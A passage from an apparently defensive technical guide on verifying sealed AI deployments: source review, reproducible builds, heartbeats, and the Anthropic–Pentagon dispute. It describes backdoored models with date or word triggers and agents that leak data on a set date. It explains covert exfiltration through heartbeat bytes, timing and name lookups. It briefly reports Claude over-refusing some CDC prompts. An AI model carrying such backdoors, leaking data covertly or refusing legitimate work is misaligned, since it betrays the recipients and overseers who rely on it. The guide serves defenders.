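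Other developers may refuse to let the recipient review their serving code, because it can contain the methods that make a model fast and cheap to run. It also usually reveals the model's architecture, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list among the things an owner wants to hide. Review is more awkward in a sealed deployment because the developer fears that the recipient will steal the weights, and a recipient who finds a flaw in the code might use it instead of reporting it.

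A developer could open only part of the software to inspection. A small outer program would handle all requests, answers, files and network traffic, and the closed engine would run in a compartment where it could communicate only through that program. The hospital would review the outer program and the mechanism that isolates the engine. This protects the engine's trade secrets, but the developer has to design the software that way from the start.

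### Seven ways to get assurance

The options below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. Most recipients will want several, since reviewing source code helps little without evidence that the server runs that code.

| Option | What the recipient learns | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | What the developer has promised | Legal fees | A breach that nobody notices |
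| Outside audit | What experts found in one version | Expert fees for each major version | Later changes and unsafe settings |
| Component list | Which outside software the image contains | Little, if the developer already keeps one | Flaws in the developer's own code |
| Confidential source review | What the source code would do | Skilled reviewers and a willing developer | A different program on the server |
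| Reproducible build | Whether the reviewed source produced the running program | A strictly controlled build process | Flaws that the reviewers missed |
| Public log | Whether the build is on a list that everyone can see | Publishing each build and watching the list | A bad build that nobody examines |
| Formal proof | That the program cannot do certain things, whatever the input | Rare specialists, and simple software | Anything outside the proved property |

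### What a promise is worth

A contract can forbid the developer from keeping records and entitle the hospital to damages if it does. Hosted AI services offer a similar promise, called zero data retention, not to store prompts or answers after replying.

Recent tests of hosted services give some idea of how well such promises hold. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported an experiment by the security company Dragos. The team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used services between July and November, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). Each prompt contained unique web links and working passwords or keys, some of them for empty Amazon cloud accounts. If anyone opened a link or tried a key, the researchers knew which prompt that person or program had read.

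Attackers had broken into three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Even if a provider intends to delete its customers' prompts, an attacker can copy them first.

Other failures involved no break-in. One Chinese AI laboratory's systems extracted links from about two-thirds of requests marked for no collection or zero retention, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary. The developer MiniMax acknowledged that its security monitor had saved links from such requests and automatically opened some of them. It said it had found no other disclosure to third parties in the requests it checked. The software company Notion disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a zero-retention contract, as Kang notes in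 *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (2026).

OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to many providers, dropped three of them and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that some withdrawals were only precautions, so 125 is not a count of proven violations.

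All these cases concern hosted services, where the prompts travel to someone else's computers. A hospital that runs a sealed model on its own hardware doesn't risk having its prompts stolen from a hosting company or passed through a chain of resellers. However, a developer could easily include a security monitor like MiniMax's in a sealed image, and the hospital would have no more chance of noticing it than MiniMax's customers did.

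The hospital can use Dragos's method by adding invented patients to its test records, each with a unique web link or a working password that gives access to nothing valuable. If anyone uses one, that record has left the hospital, but the hospital learns little if nobody does, because a developer could keep the records without using the links or passwords.

### Audits, component lists and source review

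An outside audit gives the hospital an expert opinion without requiring it to employ experts. Trail of Bits, for example, found 28 issues when it reviewed WhatsApp's system. Such audits are rare among the smaller companies that sell confidential AI services. Miller knows of one professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI and similar services, a 2025 review of a shared component called dstack.

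Volunteers have examined much of the rest, with mixed results. The app maker teemoon had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July 2026. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy kept outsiders away from them. But it missed the flaw in the proxy and the function that could run code, and the attacker needed both. Miller also describes a weakness in the encryption of another service, Venice, that four volunteer reviews missed, including one of his own.

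These failures show that published code can still be unsafe. They also suggest that auditors should be instructed to examine the settings and surrounding programs as well as the main program, and to try to combine small weaknesses into an attack. In another November breach, at the confidential-computing company Phala, the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, which reading the source code alone would not have shown.

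A component list, often called a software bill of materials, names every outside program and library in the image, with version numbers. It doesn't cover the developer's own code, but it is easy to produce and very useful when someone reports a flaw in outside software. When NEAR AI reported the SGLang flaw, a hospital with such a list could have checked within minutes whether its sealed server contained SGLang, instead of waiting for the developer to tell it. The list should include the hash of the image it describes, so that the hospital doesn't rely on a list for an older version.

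In a confidential source review, the hospital's experts read the code under a non-disclosure agreement, perhaps on a computer in the developer's office. They can look for the specific things the hospital cares about, such as a log that includes patients' names. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) points out that vendors often don't want to show trade secrets to outside auditors, and proposes auditing inside a TEE instead.

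Imamura describes a detailed design for such an audit. The developer puts its source code into a TEE that runs an open auditing program. The program checks the code with agreed tools and issues a signed statement with the code's hash, the tools' settings and the results. A similar program builds the software in a TEE and issues a statement linking the code's hash to the finished program's measurement. The hospital compares these statements with the attestation from its own server and learns, without seeing the code, that the running program came from code that produced those audit results.

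The tools could include an AI model. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) suggests having a model check closed code against a customer's stated concerns, and calls the result a "soft guarantee". That term seems right because a model, like a human reviewer, can overlook a leak.

A developer could run many such audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises customers to specify the tools and settings themselves. The audit should also run on a neutral company's machine, because a developer who held the machine might forge the results with a key extracted as in TEE.fail, and a customer who held it might steal the code. Imamura's working prototype runs a syntax check and a standard security scanner on a Python script and produces the signed result. It is unlikely to handle a full model server yet.

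### From source code to measurement

Suppose the hospital's reviewer reads version 2.4 of the serving software and finds no code that stores scans. The reviewer still has to find out whether the server in the basement runs that version. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to four characters.

1. The reviewer computes a hash of the source code, 5b1e, and writes it in the report. Everyone can now agree on which code the review covered.
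2. The developer supplies the build instructions, including the compiler version, the exact libraries and the name of the folder to build in. The reviewer follows them on a separate computer and produces a guest image.
3. A measurement tool works out what the processor would report if it loaded this image. The answer is c07d.
4. The reviewer sends a fresh challenge to the hospital's server and checks the signed reply. The measurement in it is also c07d.

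If the hardware is sound, the server loaded the software that the reviewer read. But suppose the reviewer had built it a little differently:

| What the reviewer builds | Measurement | Same as the server? |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewed source, following the instructions exactly | c07d | Yes |
| The same source, with today's date inserted by the compiler | 48fa | No |
| The same source, built in a folder with another name | e913 | No |
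| The source with one extra line that saves every scan | 2b66 | No |

The date is harmless and the extra line is a serious leak, but both change the hash, and the hash doesn't show how much of the program has changed. A mismatch is therefore meaningful only if the developer has first removed the harmless causes, for example by using a fixed date. A build is called reproducible if the same source always produces an identical program.

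Most TEE software can't be checked against its source code by outsiders. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 TEE deployments, of which 88 lacked source code, a reference measurement or both. The researchers tested the remaining 27 and reproduced the measurement for seven using public instructions and for three more with the developers' help. The other 105 deployments (91%) were not reproducible.

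Most of the causes they found were mundane. Microsoft's CCF matched only after its developers revealed the folder in which they had built it. Gramine's instructions named one version of Linux, but the official release was built on another. Two products generated a new certificate during each build, so no two builds could match. A developer of sealed models can avoid that mistake by keeping certificates and other secrets out of the image and adding them after attestation.

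Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used build systems designed for reproducibility were reproducible, compared with about 5% of those with no stated build system. Only one of the 12 developers Wilde and colleagues interviewed said that reproducibility was a priority. A developer who has never tried a reproducible build may need months to get one working, so a hospital should ask for a successful test build before it signs the contract.

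Even a perfect match does not rule out malicious code. If the developer and the reviewer use the same compromised compiler, both will produce the same malicious program from clean source code, as *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes.

A hospital that doesn't want to rebuild the software itself could accept an attested build. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a system that builds software inside a CVM and records the source version, libraries, tools and resulting hashes in a document backed by the hardware's signature. The customer checks that signature and compares a few hashes. This is easier than getting two computers to produce identical files, but the customer has to trust the chip vendor for the machine that built the software as well as the one that runs it.

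### Public logs of approved builds

A review by one hospital doesn't protect another, because the developer could still prepare a special version for a particular customer. A public log makes such a version harder to hide. The developer adds the measurement of every approved build to a list that anyone can read and nobody can edit without being detected.

Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for an iPhone. It publishes the software for outside inspection, and a phone sends data only to a server whose attested software appears in the log. Apple has since extended the service to Google's data centres. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) says the service uses an open-source host stack there.

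A hospital's gateway could follow the same rule as Apple's phones and refuse to send scans to a server whose build is missing from the log. The developer wouldn't need to publish any code, because the log would list only hashes, which reveal almost nothing about the code. If a court ordered the developer to spy on one government agency, the developer would have to add the altered build to the log, where other customers might see it and ask about it. A site with no internet connection would need someone to bring in a signed copy of the log with each update.

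Nobody can tell from the log whether a build is safe, because the hashes will match even if every customer receives the same leaky program. Miller values the log because auditors can use it after an incident to establish what ran on a particular day. Customers without a public log can get some of the benefit by comparing hashes with one another, if their contracts allow it.

### Proving that the software keeps nothing

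Testing and reading can miss a case nobody thought of. A formal proof is a mathematical argument that covers every possible input, and a computer can check each step. In December 2026 Kang published Confine, which contains two such proofs about how AI software handles private data.

Bastion proves that the compiled version of llama2.c, a short public program that runs Llama models, cannot create, change or delete files and can write its output only to one designated private channel. The proof holds for any weights with the layout of Llama-2-7B. This is very close to what a sealed deployment needs, since the hospital could check the proof without seeing the weights, and the developer could retrain the model without a new proof.

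Verity gives a broader proof for one small model, Qwen3-0.6B. It proves that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that the answer returns through the encrypted channel of the person who asked. This rules out a kind of leak that can happen without any stored files. The server keeps intermediate results in memory while the model writes an answer, and if it reuses that memory carelessly, details from one patient's record could affect the next patient's report.

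These models have about 0.6 billion and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest. A hospital's model might also run across several GPUs, using server software far more complicated than llama2.c. Anyone offering a proof for such a system should state exactly which program it covers. A proof that the software writes no files doesn't rule out that it opens a network connection.

The hospital also has to know that the running program is the one the proof covers, and checks of this can go wrong. Kang and colleagues audited six TEE-based AI systems and found nine recurring types of failure. In some cases, verification succeeded even though the server was using the wrong model. In others, there was no evidence that the processor and the GPU had taken part in the same computation.

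For now, a recipient with strict requirements could ask for a proof about only the outer program that handles files and network traffic. That program can be small, and most of the leaks that worry a reviewer would have to pass through it.

### Behaviour that the code doesn't contain

A flawless serving program can still run a model that gives harmful answers, because the answers depend on the weights. Someone can train a model to behave well until it encounters a particular word, date or situation, called the trigger. Researchers call this a backdoor.

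The trigger can look ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year appearing in a model's instructions, and notes that such models pass standard safety evaluations. A sealed model could read chest scans correctly throughout the hospital's trial and start missing tumours the following January. Researchers deliberately altered the models in these studies, so the studies show that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

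If the reviewed software lets the model send out nothing except its answers, a backdoor can do harm only through those answers. The danger grows when the model works as an agent that can send email or search a database. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes agents that pass standard benchmarks but begin leaking data on a chosen date, although monitoring their use of tools can expose them. The hospital should therefore run those tools outside the sealed area, under its own control, and log every request the model makes to them.

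### What researchers can find with access to the weights

Detection works best for people who can see inside the model. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to recover a backdoor's trigger without knowing it in advance, partly by looking at which words the model attends to. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On models trained to write insecure code, where the output varies more, it recovered a working trigger for most of the six tested. The largest model in the evaluation had 14 billion parameters.

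*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to find phrases close to the trigger, even when none of those phrases sets off the hidden behavior. In a model triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT", it found phrases about deployment. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for the trigger in the model's weights.

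The recipient of a sealed model can't run any of these tools, because it can't see the weights or the internal activity. It could ask someone else to run them inside a TEE. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a developer supplies an encrypted model and an auditor supplies encrypted tests. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox and signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model and the tests. If the hospital's server reports the same hash for its weights, the hospital knows the result applies to its model.

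"Attestable Audits" covers safety benchmarks, but a backdoor scanner could run in the same way. The developer would want to limit what the scanner can report, since a program that reads the weights could also copy them into its results. The developer would probably accept a short verdict and a list of suspected triggers.

Open serving software also makes continuous monitoring possible. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes, simple programs that examine a model's internal activity. In detecting when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave, they scored above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. The serving software already has access to this activity, so a developer could include a probe that sends the hospital only an alarm. However, the score comes from controlled experiments, and a probe might do worse on a backdoor designed to evade it.

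### What the recipient can test from outside

Without help from the developer, the hospital can only send the model inputs and examine its answers (black-box testing). *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) shows that this can work. The method compares the meaning of a model's answers with a baseline of safe answers and mixes in questions with known answers. It was 92.5% accurate on a backdoored model, with no false positives, but the researchers knew that the model had a backdoor and could test it with the trigger present.

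The hospital doesn't know the trigger, so its chances of finding it depend on how often the trigger appears in its tests. Suppose the trigger appears in one scan record out of 10,000 and causes an obvious error. A trial of 1,000 records has about a 10% chance of including at least one such record, because 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095. The hospital would need about 30,000 records for a 95% chance. If the trigger is a long secret phrase that never appears in ordinary records, no realistic number of tests will find it.

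This pessimism has a mathematical basis. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, how to add a backdoor to a model so that nobody who can only query it could feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Better black-box testing therefore cannot fully solve the problem.

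A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase is less useful against a hospital, because someone has to get the phrase into a patient's record. The hospital can more usefully look for triggers that would occur naturally. It can put future dates in the records and instructions, and vary the clinic names, scanner models, languages and patients' ages while keeping the scan the same. If the report changes when only the clinic's name does, the hospital should find out why, whether the cause is a backdoor or an ordinary training mistake.

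Some harmful behaviour is hard to recognise. A model that misses slightly more tumours in one group of patients will appear to have an ordinary error rate unless the hospital has enough independently checked cases from that group to notice the difference. Radiologists can continue to read a random sample of scans without seeing the model's report first, and every few months the hospital can compare their findings with the model's for each group.

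The hospital can tell whether its past tests still apply by checking whether the weights' hash has changed. If an update changes only the serving software, the hospital needs a new software review and a quick rerun of its fixed set of old scans. If the weights change, the past results, however good, came from a different model, and the hospital should test the new one fully before radiologists use it.

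## Controlling whether the sealed model contacts its owner

The hospital can compare hashes to tell when its model has changed, but the developer also wants information from the server. An attestation soon goes out of date, so the developer may require a heartbeat, which is a regular message from the sealed deployment to its owner. The model stops running without it.

The recipient has good reason to object to a heartbeat, which needs an opening in the closed network that protects the recipient's records. The recipient would prefer no contact, or only messages that its own staff can read. If it allows the heartbeat, it has to trust the program that uses the opening. But a developer that accepts the recipient's preference may never learn that a customer is still running a version with a known flaw.

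### Google's connected server

Google sells its Gemini models for use on customers' premises in two versions, one connected to the internet and one air-gapped (cut off from outside networks). The documentation for the connected version, which Google calls a public preview, shows how much contact a developer may ask for.

The customer buys and maintains the server, while Google supplies, deploys and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. That includes the host's software as well as the CVMs. The recipient runs the host in NVIDIA's design, but in Google's a bank would own a machine that Google largely administers. The bank can't rely on the host to monitor the CVMs, so it has to run its checks on its own network equipment.

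Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* and the related pages describe the set-up, which a bank would go through roughly like this:

1. The bank buys the certified Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, in exactly the configuration Google specifies.
2. It subscribes to Intel's certificate service and gives Google the access keys for its account, so that Google can check the server's attestation.
3. It runs a Google test program on the server with full administrator rights. The program also needs the login for the management controller, a small separate computer that can control the server even when the server is off.
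4. It sends Google the test results, the server's service tag, and a code from each data disk that can wipe and reset the disk.
5. A Google technician visits and installs the software, replacing the operating system that the bank used for the test.
6. The bank's staff use Google Cloud commands to create an endpoint, the address to which the bank's applications will send prompts.

The bank should ask whether it can change the management controller's login after the third step, because anyone with that login can restart the server.

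Applications can reach the endpoint only from the bank's own network, so prompts don't have to cross the internet. But Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints* explains that staff create, list and delete endpoints through Google Cloud. Google therefore knows which models the bank has deployed. The sample commands on that page turn off the check of the server's certificate. The bank should turn it back on, or an intruder on its network could pose as the model and collect prompts.

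The model needs an internet connection to keep running. Google Cloud says the attestation service maintains a heartbeat between the server and Google. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the CVMs shut down until it returns. The loan officers would not notice a 20-minute network fault, but a 40-minute fault would leave them without the model for at least 10 minutes.

### What the firewall has to let through

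Google publishes the connections that a customer's firewall must allow. The table groups them by purpose and adds what a bank could learn by watching each one.

| Purpose | Destination | What the bank could see |
|---|---|---|
| First start-up | Google, port 80 | Probably the contents, since this port normally carries unencrypted traffic |
| Management, attestation, recitation checks and model downloads | Google, port 443 | Sizes and times |
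| Other management traffic | Google, ports 443 and 444 | Sizes and times |
| Looking up internet names | Google, port 53 | The names the server asks for |
| Setting the clock | Google, port 123 | Requests for the time |
| Intel's attestation service | One address, port 443 | Sizes and times |

The list is short, but it opens the firewall to 1,035 addresses, all but one of them for Google's services. Four jobs share the same addresses and port, so a firewall that filters by address and port can't allow attestation while blocking management commands or a new model.

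Google lists the recitation check among the services outside the customer's site but doesn't specify there what the server sends. In Google's hosted Gemini service, "recitation" refers to an answer that repeats existing material too closely. A service can't check an answer without receiving the answer or something computed from it. Sending either would be hard to reconcile with the promise in Google's overview that customers can keep all of their data on their premises. Before signing anything, the bank should ask exactly what the check transmits and whether Google can run it locally or turn it off.

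Google also requires a connection that can upload at least 100 megabits per second. At that speed, the server could send about 1.08 terabytes out of the building in a day. It may send very little, but the bank should set its own limit because the connection can carry so much.

### What the logs contain

Google Cloud says logging is always enabled. Customers read the logs in Google Cloud's web console, so the entries leave the site.

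The server also exports metrics, which Google lists individually. They include the number of successful and failed requests, the number of unique users, the length of prompts and answers, response times, separate processing times for images, audio and video, and the temperature, power use and errors of each GPU. None of the listed metrics contains the text of a prompt, but they could still reveal information about the customer. For example, a sudden run of very long requests at night might suggest that the bank is preparing a takeover.

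The logs are harder to judge because Google names the type of resource they describe but doesn't list the fields in an entry. An entry about a failed request might contain only an error code or also the prompt that caused the error.

The bank can test this by sending one normal prompt and one deliberately faulty one, each with a different made-up customer name, and then searching the logs for both names. If either name appears, the logs contain prompt text. If neither does, prompt text could still appear in entries the bank can't see, or after kinds of error it didn't try.

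### The versions without a connection

The air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud needs no heartbeat, but the customer can't supply its own server. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes this version as fully disconnected and running on purpose-built hardware that Google supplies. Google gives up its regular check on the machine, but it can inspect the machine before delivery and knows exactly what it shipped.

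Cirrascale (2026), a computing company that also supplies Gemini servers, announced that it would offer Gemini in both connected and fully air-gapped environments. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that the server could run disconnected on hardware belonging to Cirrascale or the customer. This doesn't match either version described on Google's own pages, where the disconnected version runs on Google's hardware and the version on customers' hardware has a heartbeat. A buyer should make sure the contract states which version it is getting and how long the server can run without contact.

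Driggers also said that the model exists only in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power: "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone." This is a seller's claim, and it is incomplete for a disconnected server, which must keep a copy of the weights on a disk to restart after a power cut without downloading anything. Presumably Driggers meant the readable copy. The encrypted copy would then remain on the disk, and its protection would depend on who can get the key.

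He also claimed that the server clears users' inputs by default when a session ends. The bank would need the same evidence as for any other sealed program, such as a review of the serving software.

A disconnected model still needs replacing when a new version comes out. Driggers said the server can connect briefly to Google over a private line, or Cirrascale can swap it for one with the new model. He said the old server would be purged first. The bank would still do better to keep the old server's disks. Google's parts list for the connected server includes a Dell service called Keep Your Hard Drive, and a bank could ask for the same right when Cirrascale swaps a server.

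### How the recipient can control the contact

A recipient that accepts some contact can limit it from outside the sealed server, without the developer's code.

1. **List every destination.** The developer should give the address, port and purpose of each connection, how often the server will use it, and the largest message it will send. Where several purposes share an address, the bank should ask the developer to separate them.
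2. **Deny the rest.** The bank's firewall should block everything that isn't on the list, in both directions. This includes the management controller, which has its own network port. Google tells customers to connect that port to a separate switch, and the bank can leave that switch without any route to the internet.
3. **Route the contact through a relay.** The relay is a computer that the bank controls. The sealed server can reach only the relay, which makes the outside connection on its behalf.
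4. **Record sizes and times.** A few weeks of records establish what is normal. The relay can then cut the connection if the server sends more than an agreed amount in a day.
5. **Cut the link and watch.** The bank unplugs the connection at a quiet time, keeps sending prompts, and notes how long the model works and which addresses it tries to reach.

The relay should also answer the server's requests to look up internet names, because a program can hide data in them. If the program looks up a name that begins with a long string of letters, that string reaches whoever runs the rest of the name. A relay that answers only for names on the list prevents this. Google's list directs these requests to Google's own servers, so the bank would need Google's agreement to handle them itself.

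For the fourth step, the bank can compare a day when nobody uses the model with a day when staff send thousands of loan files. If messages are longer or more frequent on the second day, they depend in some way on how staff use the model. The exported metrics might explain the difference, and the developer should be able to say which ones.

The last step can show what the server does both during and after an interruption. In Google's version, the model should stop after about half an hour. If the server sends a burst of data when the connection returns, it was storing that data while offline, and the bank should ask what the data contains.

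### Why nobody can fully check an encrypted message

The relay records how much data left and when. If the server encrypted the data for the developer, these records don't show what the data were. Well-encrypted data look like random numbers, so an encrypted status report looks the same as encrypted loan records of the same length.

Companies sometimes inspect encrypted traffic by routing it through a relay that poses as the destination, decrypts everything and encrypts it again. A good key-release service will not work through such a relay, because a recipient who could read the service's replies could also read the model's key. Protecting the weights this way also prevents an honest recipient from inspecting the traffic.

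This conflict is smaller than it looks, because the key, which must stay secret from the bank, travels only inward. The outgoing attestation evidence mainly needs protection against forgery, and its signature provides that even if the bank can read all of it. The server could therefore give the relay a readable, signed statement, and the relay could encrypt it before sending it over the internet. The developer would lose only the ability to collect information without the bank's knowledge.

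Even a readable message can contain a part that nobody can interpret, such as a random value. A malicious program could put encrypted records there instead. The developer could decrypt them, but the bank would see what looked like the random value it expected.

Suppose the model sends a heartbeat every five minutes, and each one contains 32 bytes that the bank can't explain. At 288 heartbeats a day, 288 × 32 = 9,216 bytes could leave each day. At about six bytes per English word, including the space, that is roughly 1,500 words, or three pages of text. Over a year, it is about 3.4 megabytes.

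How much this matters depends on the size of the secret. A 10-megabyte chest scan would take almost three years to leave the hospital this way. But a password would fit in a single message, and if a bank customer's name, account number and income fit in 64 bytes, the details of 144 customers could leak every day.

The bank can shrink the channel by making the heartbeat less frequent. At one message an hour, the same 32 bytes add up to 768 bytes a day, and at one message a day only 32 bytes can leave. The bank should also control the timing, because a program that can send each message either on time or a second late can convey one bit per message. That adds 36 bytes a day to the five-minute heartbeat. The relay can remove this timing channel by holding every message and sending it on a fixed schedule.

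Reviewing the serving software is the only way to learn what goes into the unexplained bytes, but the limit on their number holds even if the reviewers missed something.

### Arrangements that send less

The developer and the recipient can choose from several compromises, and some of them work together.

| Arrangement | What could still leave | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed message format | Anything hidden in random values or timing | Diagnostic information, and the freedom to add new fields |
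| One-way transfer into the site | Nothing over the link | All evidence about the machine's condition |
| Cached vendor certificates | Nothing to the chip vendor, but the developer's heartbeat continues | Prompt news of revoked keys and outdated firmware |
| No connection | Nothing over a network | All evidence, quick updates and the ability to stop the model remotely |

With a fixed format, the two sides agree on every field in the heartbeat and its length, and the relay rejects any message that differs. The heartbeat may need only the evidence, a software version and a renewal request. The developer will find faults harder to diagnose, because the server can't send a crash report by itself. The bank's staff can read a report and pass it on if it contains no records.

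One-way transfer uses a data diode, a device that physically carries data in one direction only. The developer can send in updates and signed permissions, but the server can't send anything back. Each permission should let the model run until a certain date, for example a week later. This works better than sending an order to stop, which the bank could block. If the bank blocks a new permission, the model stops when the previous one expires. As with an expiring release policy, this method needs a clock that the recipient can't set back.

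Caching the vendor's certificates and revocation lists on site or with the key-release service means the server doesn't have to contact Intel, which would remove one destination from a list like Google's. The vendor signs these files and they expire, so the developer can limit how old a copy it will accept, though a shorter limit requires more frequent deliveries.

A site with no connection at all needs an on-site key service and someone to carry updates in by hand. The developer can still make its approval expire after a year, so the recipient must accept a visit or a delivery to keep using the model.

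A heartbeat can show the developer that the server still has the approved software and current patches, and it helps to enforce payment. It doesn't reliably detect theft of the weights, because heartbeats would continue during an attack like TEE.fail, which leaves the software running normally. A daily message in a fixed format would give most developers nearly as much protection as one every five minutes, and it would burden the recipient much less.

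### The power to stop the model

Whoever answers the heartbeat can stop the model by no longer answering. In Google's connected version, the model would shut down after half an hour without an answer, whether the cause was a commercial dispute, a government order, an outage at Google or accidental damage to the bank's cable.

A second internet line from another company would protect the bank against a cable failure. For the other causes, the bank needs a longer grace period and a contract that limits when the developer may refuse to renew. A three-day grace period would cover a weekend fault. The developer could keep the right to stop the model immediately in a security emergency, if the contract defines what counts as one.

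The US military raised this fear in public in 2026, in a dispute with Anthropic over its Claude models. The Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop contractual limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excludes its products from certain defence work. The department accessed Claude through partner companies' platforms, and the deployment is not reported to have used TEEs. The dispute still raised the question of what an owner can do to a model it has handed over, which also applies to sealed models.

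In a filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the government argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations". Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, also wrote in an internal memorandum that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

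Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the department used the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the evidence in more detail. Once Anthropic had supplied a model, it could not access, change or shut it down, or see prompts. One safeguard recorded risk scores for prompts, but it couldn't intervene and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. The company had no technical means of enforcing even the two limits at the centre of the dispute.

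The government offered no evidence against this account. Judge Rita Lin noted in her August 27 ruling that the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She found both the designation and the wider ban on Anthropic's products unlawful, and ruled for the company on most of its claims.

A developer with a 30-minute heartbeat could not give Anthropic's answer. It may not intend to stop the model, but the product lets it do so, and a customer that fears a dispute has to plan for that.

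### The power to change the model

On September 25, a second court, the D.C. Circuit, sided with the government two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a case about a separate designation under a different law. The majority held that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing some national-security functions, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). An owner could do that without any connection to the model, by building the change into the version it delivers.

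On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. On November 20, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

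The department had some protection against unwelcome changes. A deployed Claude model stays as it is until a new model replaces it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Judge Lin observed that the government's record did not explain why these tests would fail to find hidden biases. They can still miss a well-hidden backdoor.

Ordinary design choices can also hinder a customer's work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The court record contains no sign of malice or carelessness, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. A recipient of a sealed model may be unable to adjust such refusals itself, so it should test each new version on its own difficult but legitimate requests before accepting it.

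The recipient needs the right to delay model updates. Google's connected version downloads models through the same addresses and port it uses for attestation, so a customer who blocked downloads at the firewall would also block the heartbeat, and the model would stop. Each deployment has only one server, so a bank that wants to try a new version while staff keep using the old one may need to buy a second server.

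The developer can also force an update without sending anything, by removing the old version's measurement from the release policy so that the old version won't start again. Security sometimes requires this, as when someone finds a flaw like the one in SGLang that exposed NEAR AI's customers. The contract can set separate terms for the serving software and the weights. The recipient would have to install security fixes to the software within days but could keep the same weights for a year or more, and the developer would have to keep approving those weights.

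The contract should also cover what happens if the two sides fall out. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order still called for the company to provide its services for up to six months while the department moved to another supplier. A bank cannot order that, so its contract should set a similar period and require the developer to keep answering the heartbeat until that period ends.

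## Attesting to both sides, and what that settles

A contract can keep a model running after its developer and recipient have a dispute, but neither can use it to see what is happening inside the server. Suppliers of confidential computing offer mutual attestation for that purpose, with the developer and the recipient each checking the protected area before giving it a secret.

In mutual attestation as Red Hat defines it, one TEE proves itself to two parties. The developer checks that the TEE is genuine before sending the key to the weights, and the user checks that it runs the approved model and software before sending data. The name is slightly misleading, because "mutual" in most security protocols means that two parties prove themselves to each other. Here neither side checks the other's own computers, so both checks would still succeed even if hackers controlled the developer's whole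 office network.

Researchers also use the phrase for two TEEs that check each other. Ghosn and colleagues describe cloud customers who put each program in its own TEE and have the TEEs attest to each other before exchanging data.

### The order of events

Suppose a trade ministry wants a foreign developer's model to summarise its negotiating papers. The model runs on a server in the ministry's building, which a contractor maintains. Mutual attestation could work like this:

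1. The developer and the ministry approve the same software measurement. The developer built the program, and the ministry has reviewed it as far as the two have agreed.
2. The CVM starts and creates a pair of keys for this run. The private key never leaves protected memory.
3. The developer's key-release service challenges the CVM, checks the signed evidence and sends the key to the weights.
4. The CVM decrypts the weights and computes their hash.
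5. The ministry's gateway, the computer through which staff reach the model, sends its own challenge. The signed reply contains the software measurement, the weights' hash and the CVM's public key.
6. The gateway compares these with the approved values, opens an encrypted session using that public key, and sends the first paper.

Red Hat puts both checks before the key is released. If the ministry instead runs its check after the weights have loaded, it can confirm which weights they are.

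### Tying both checks to one running copy

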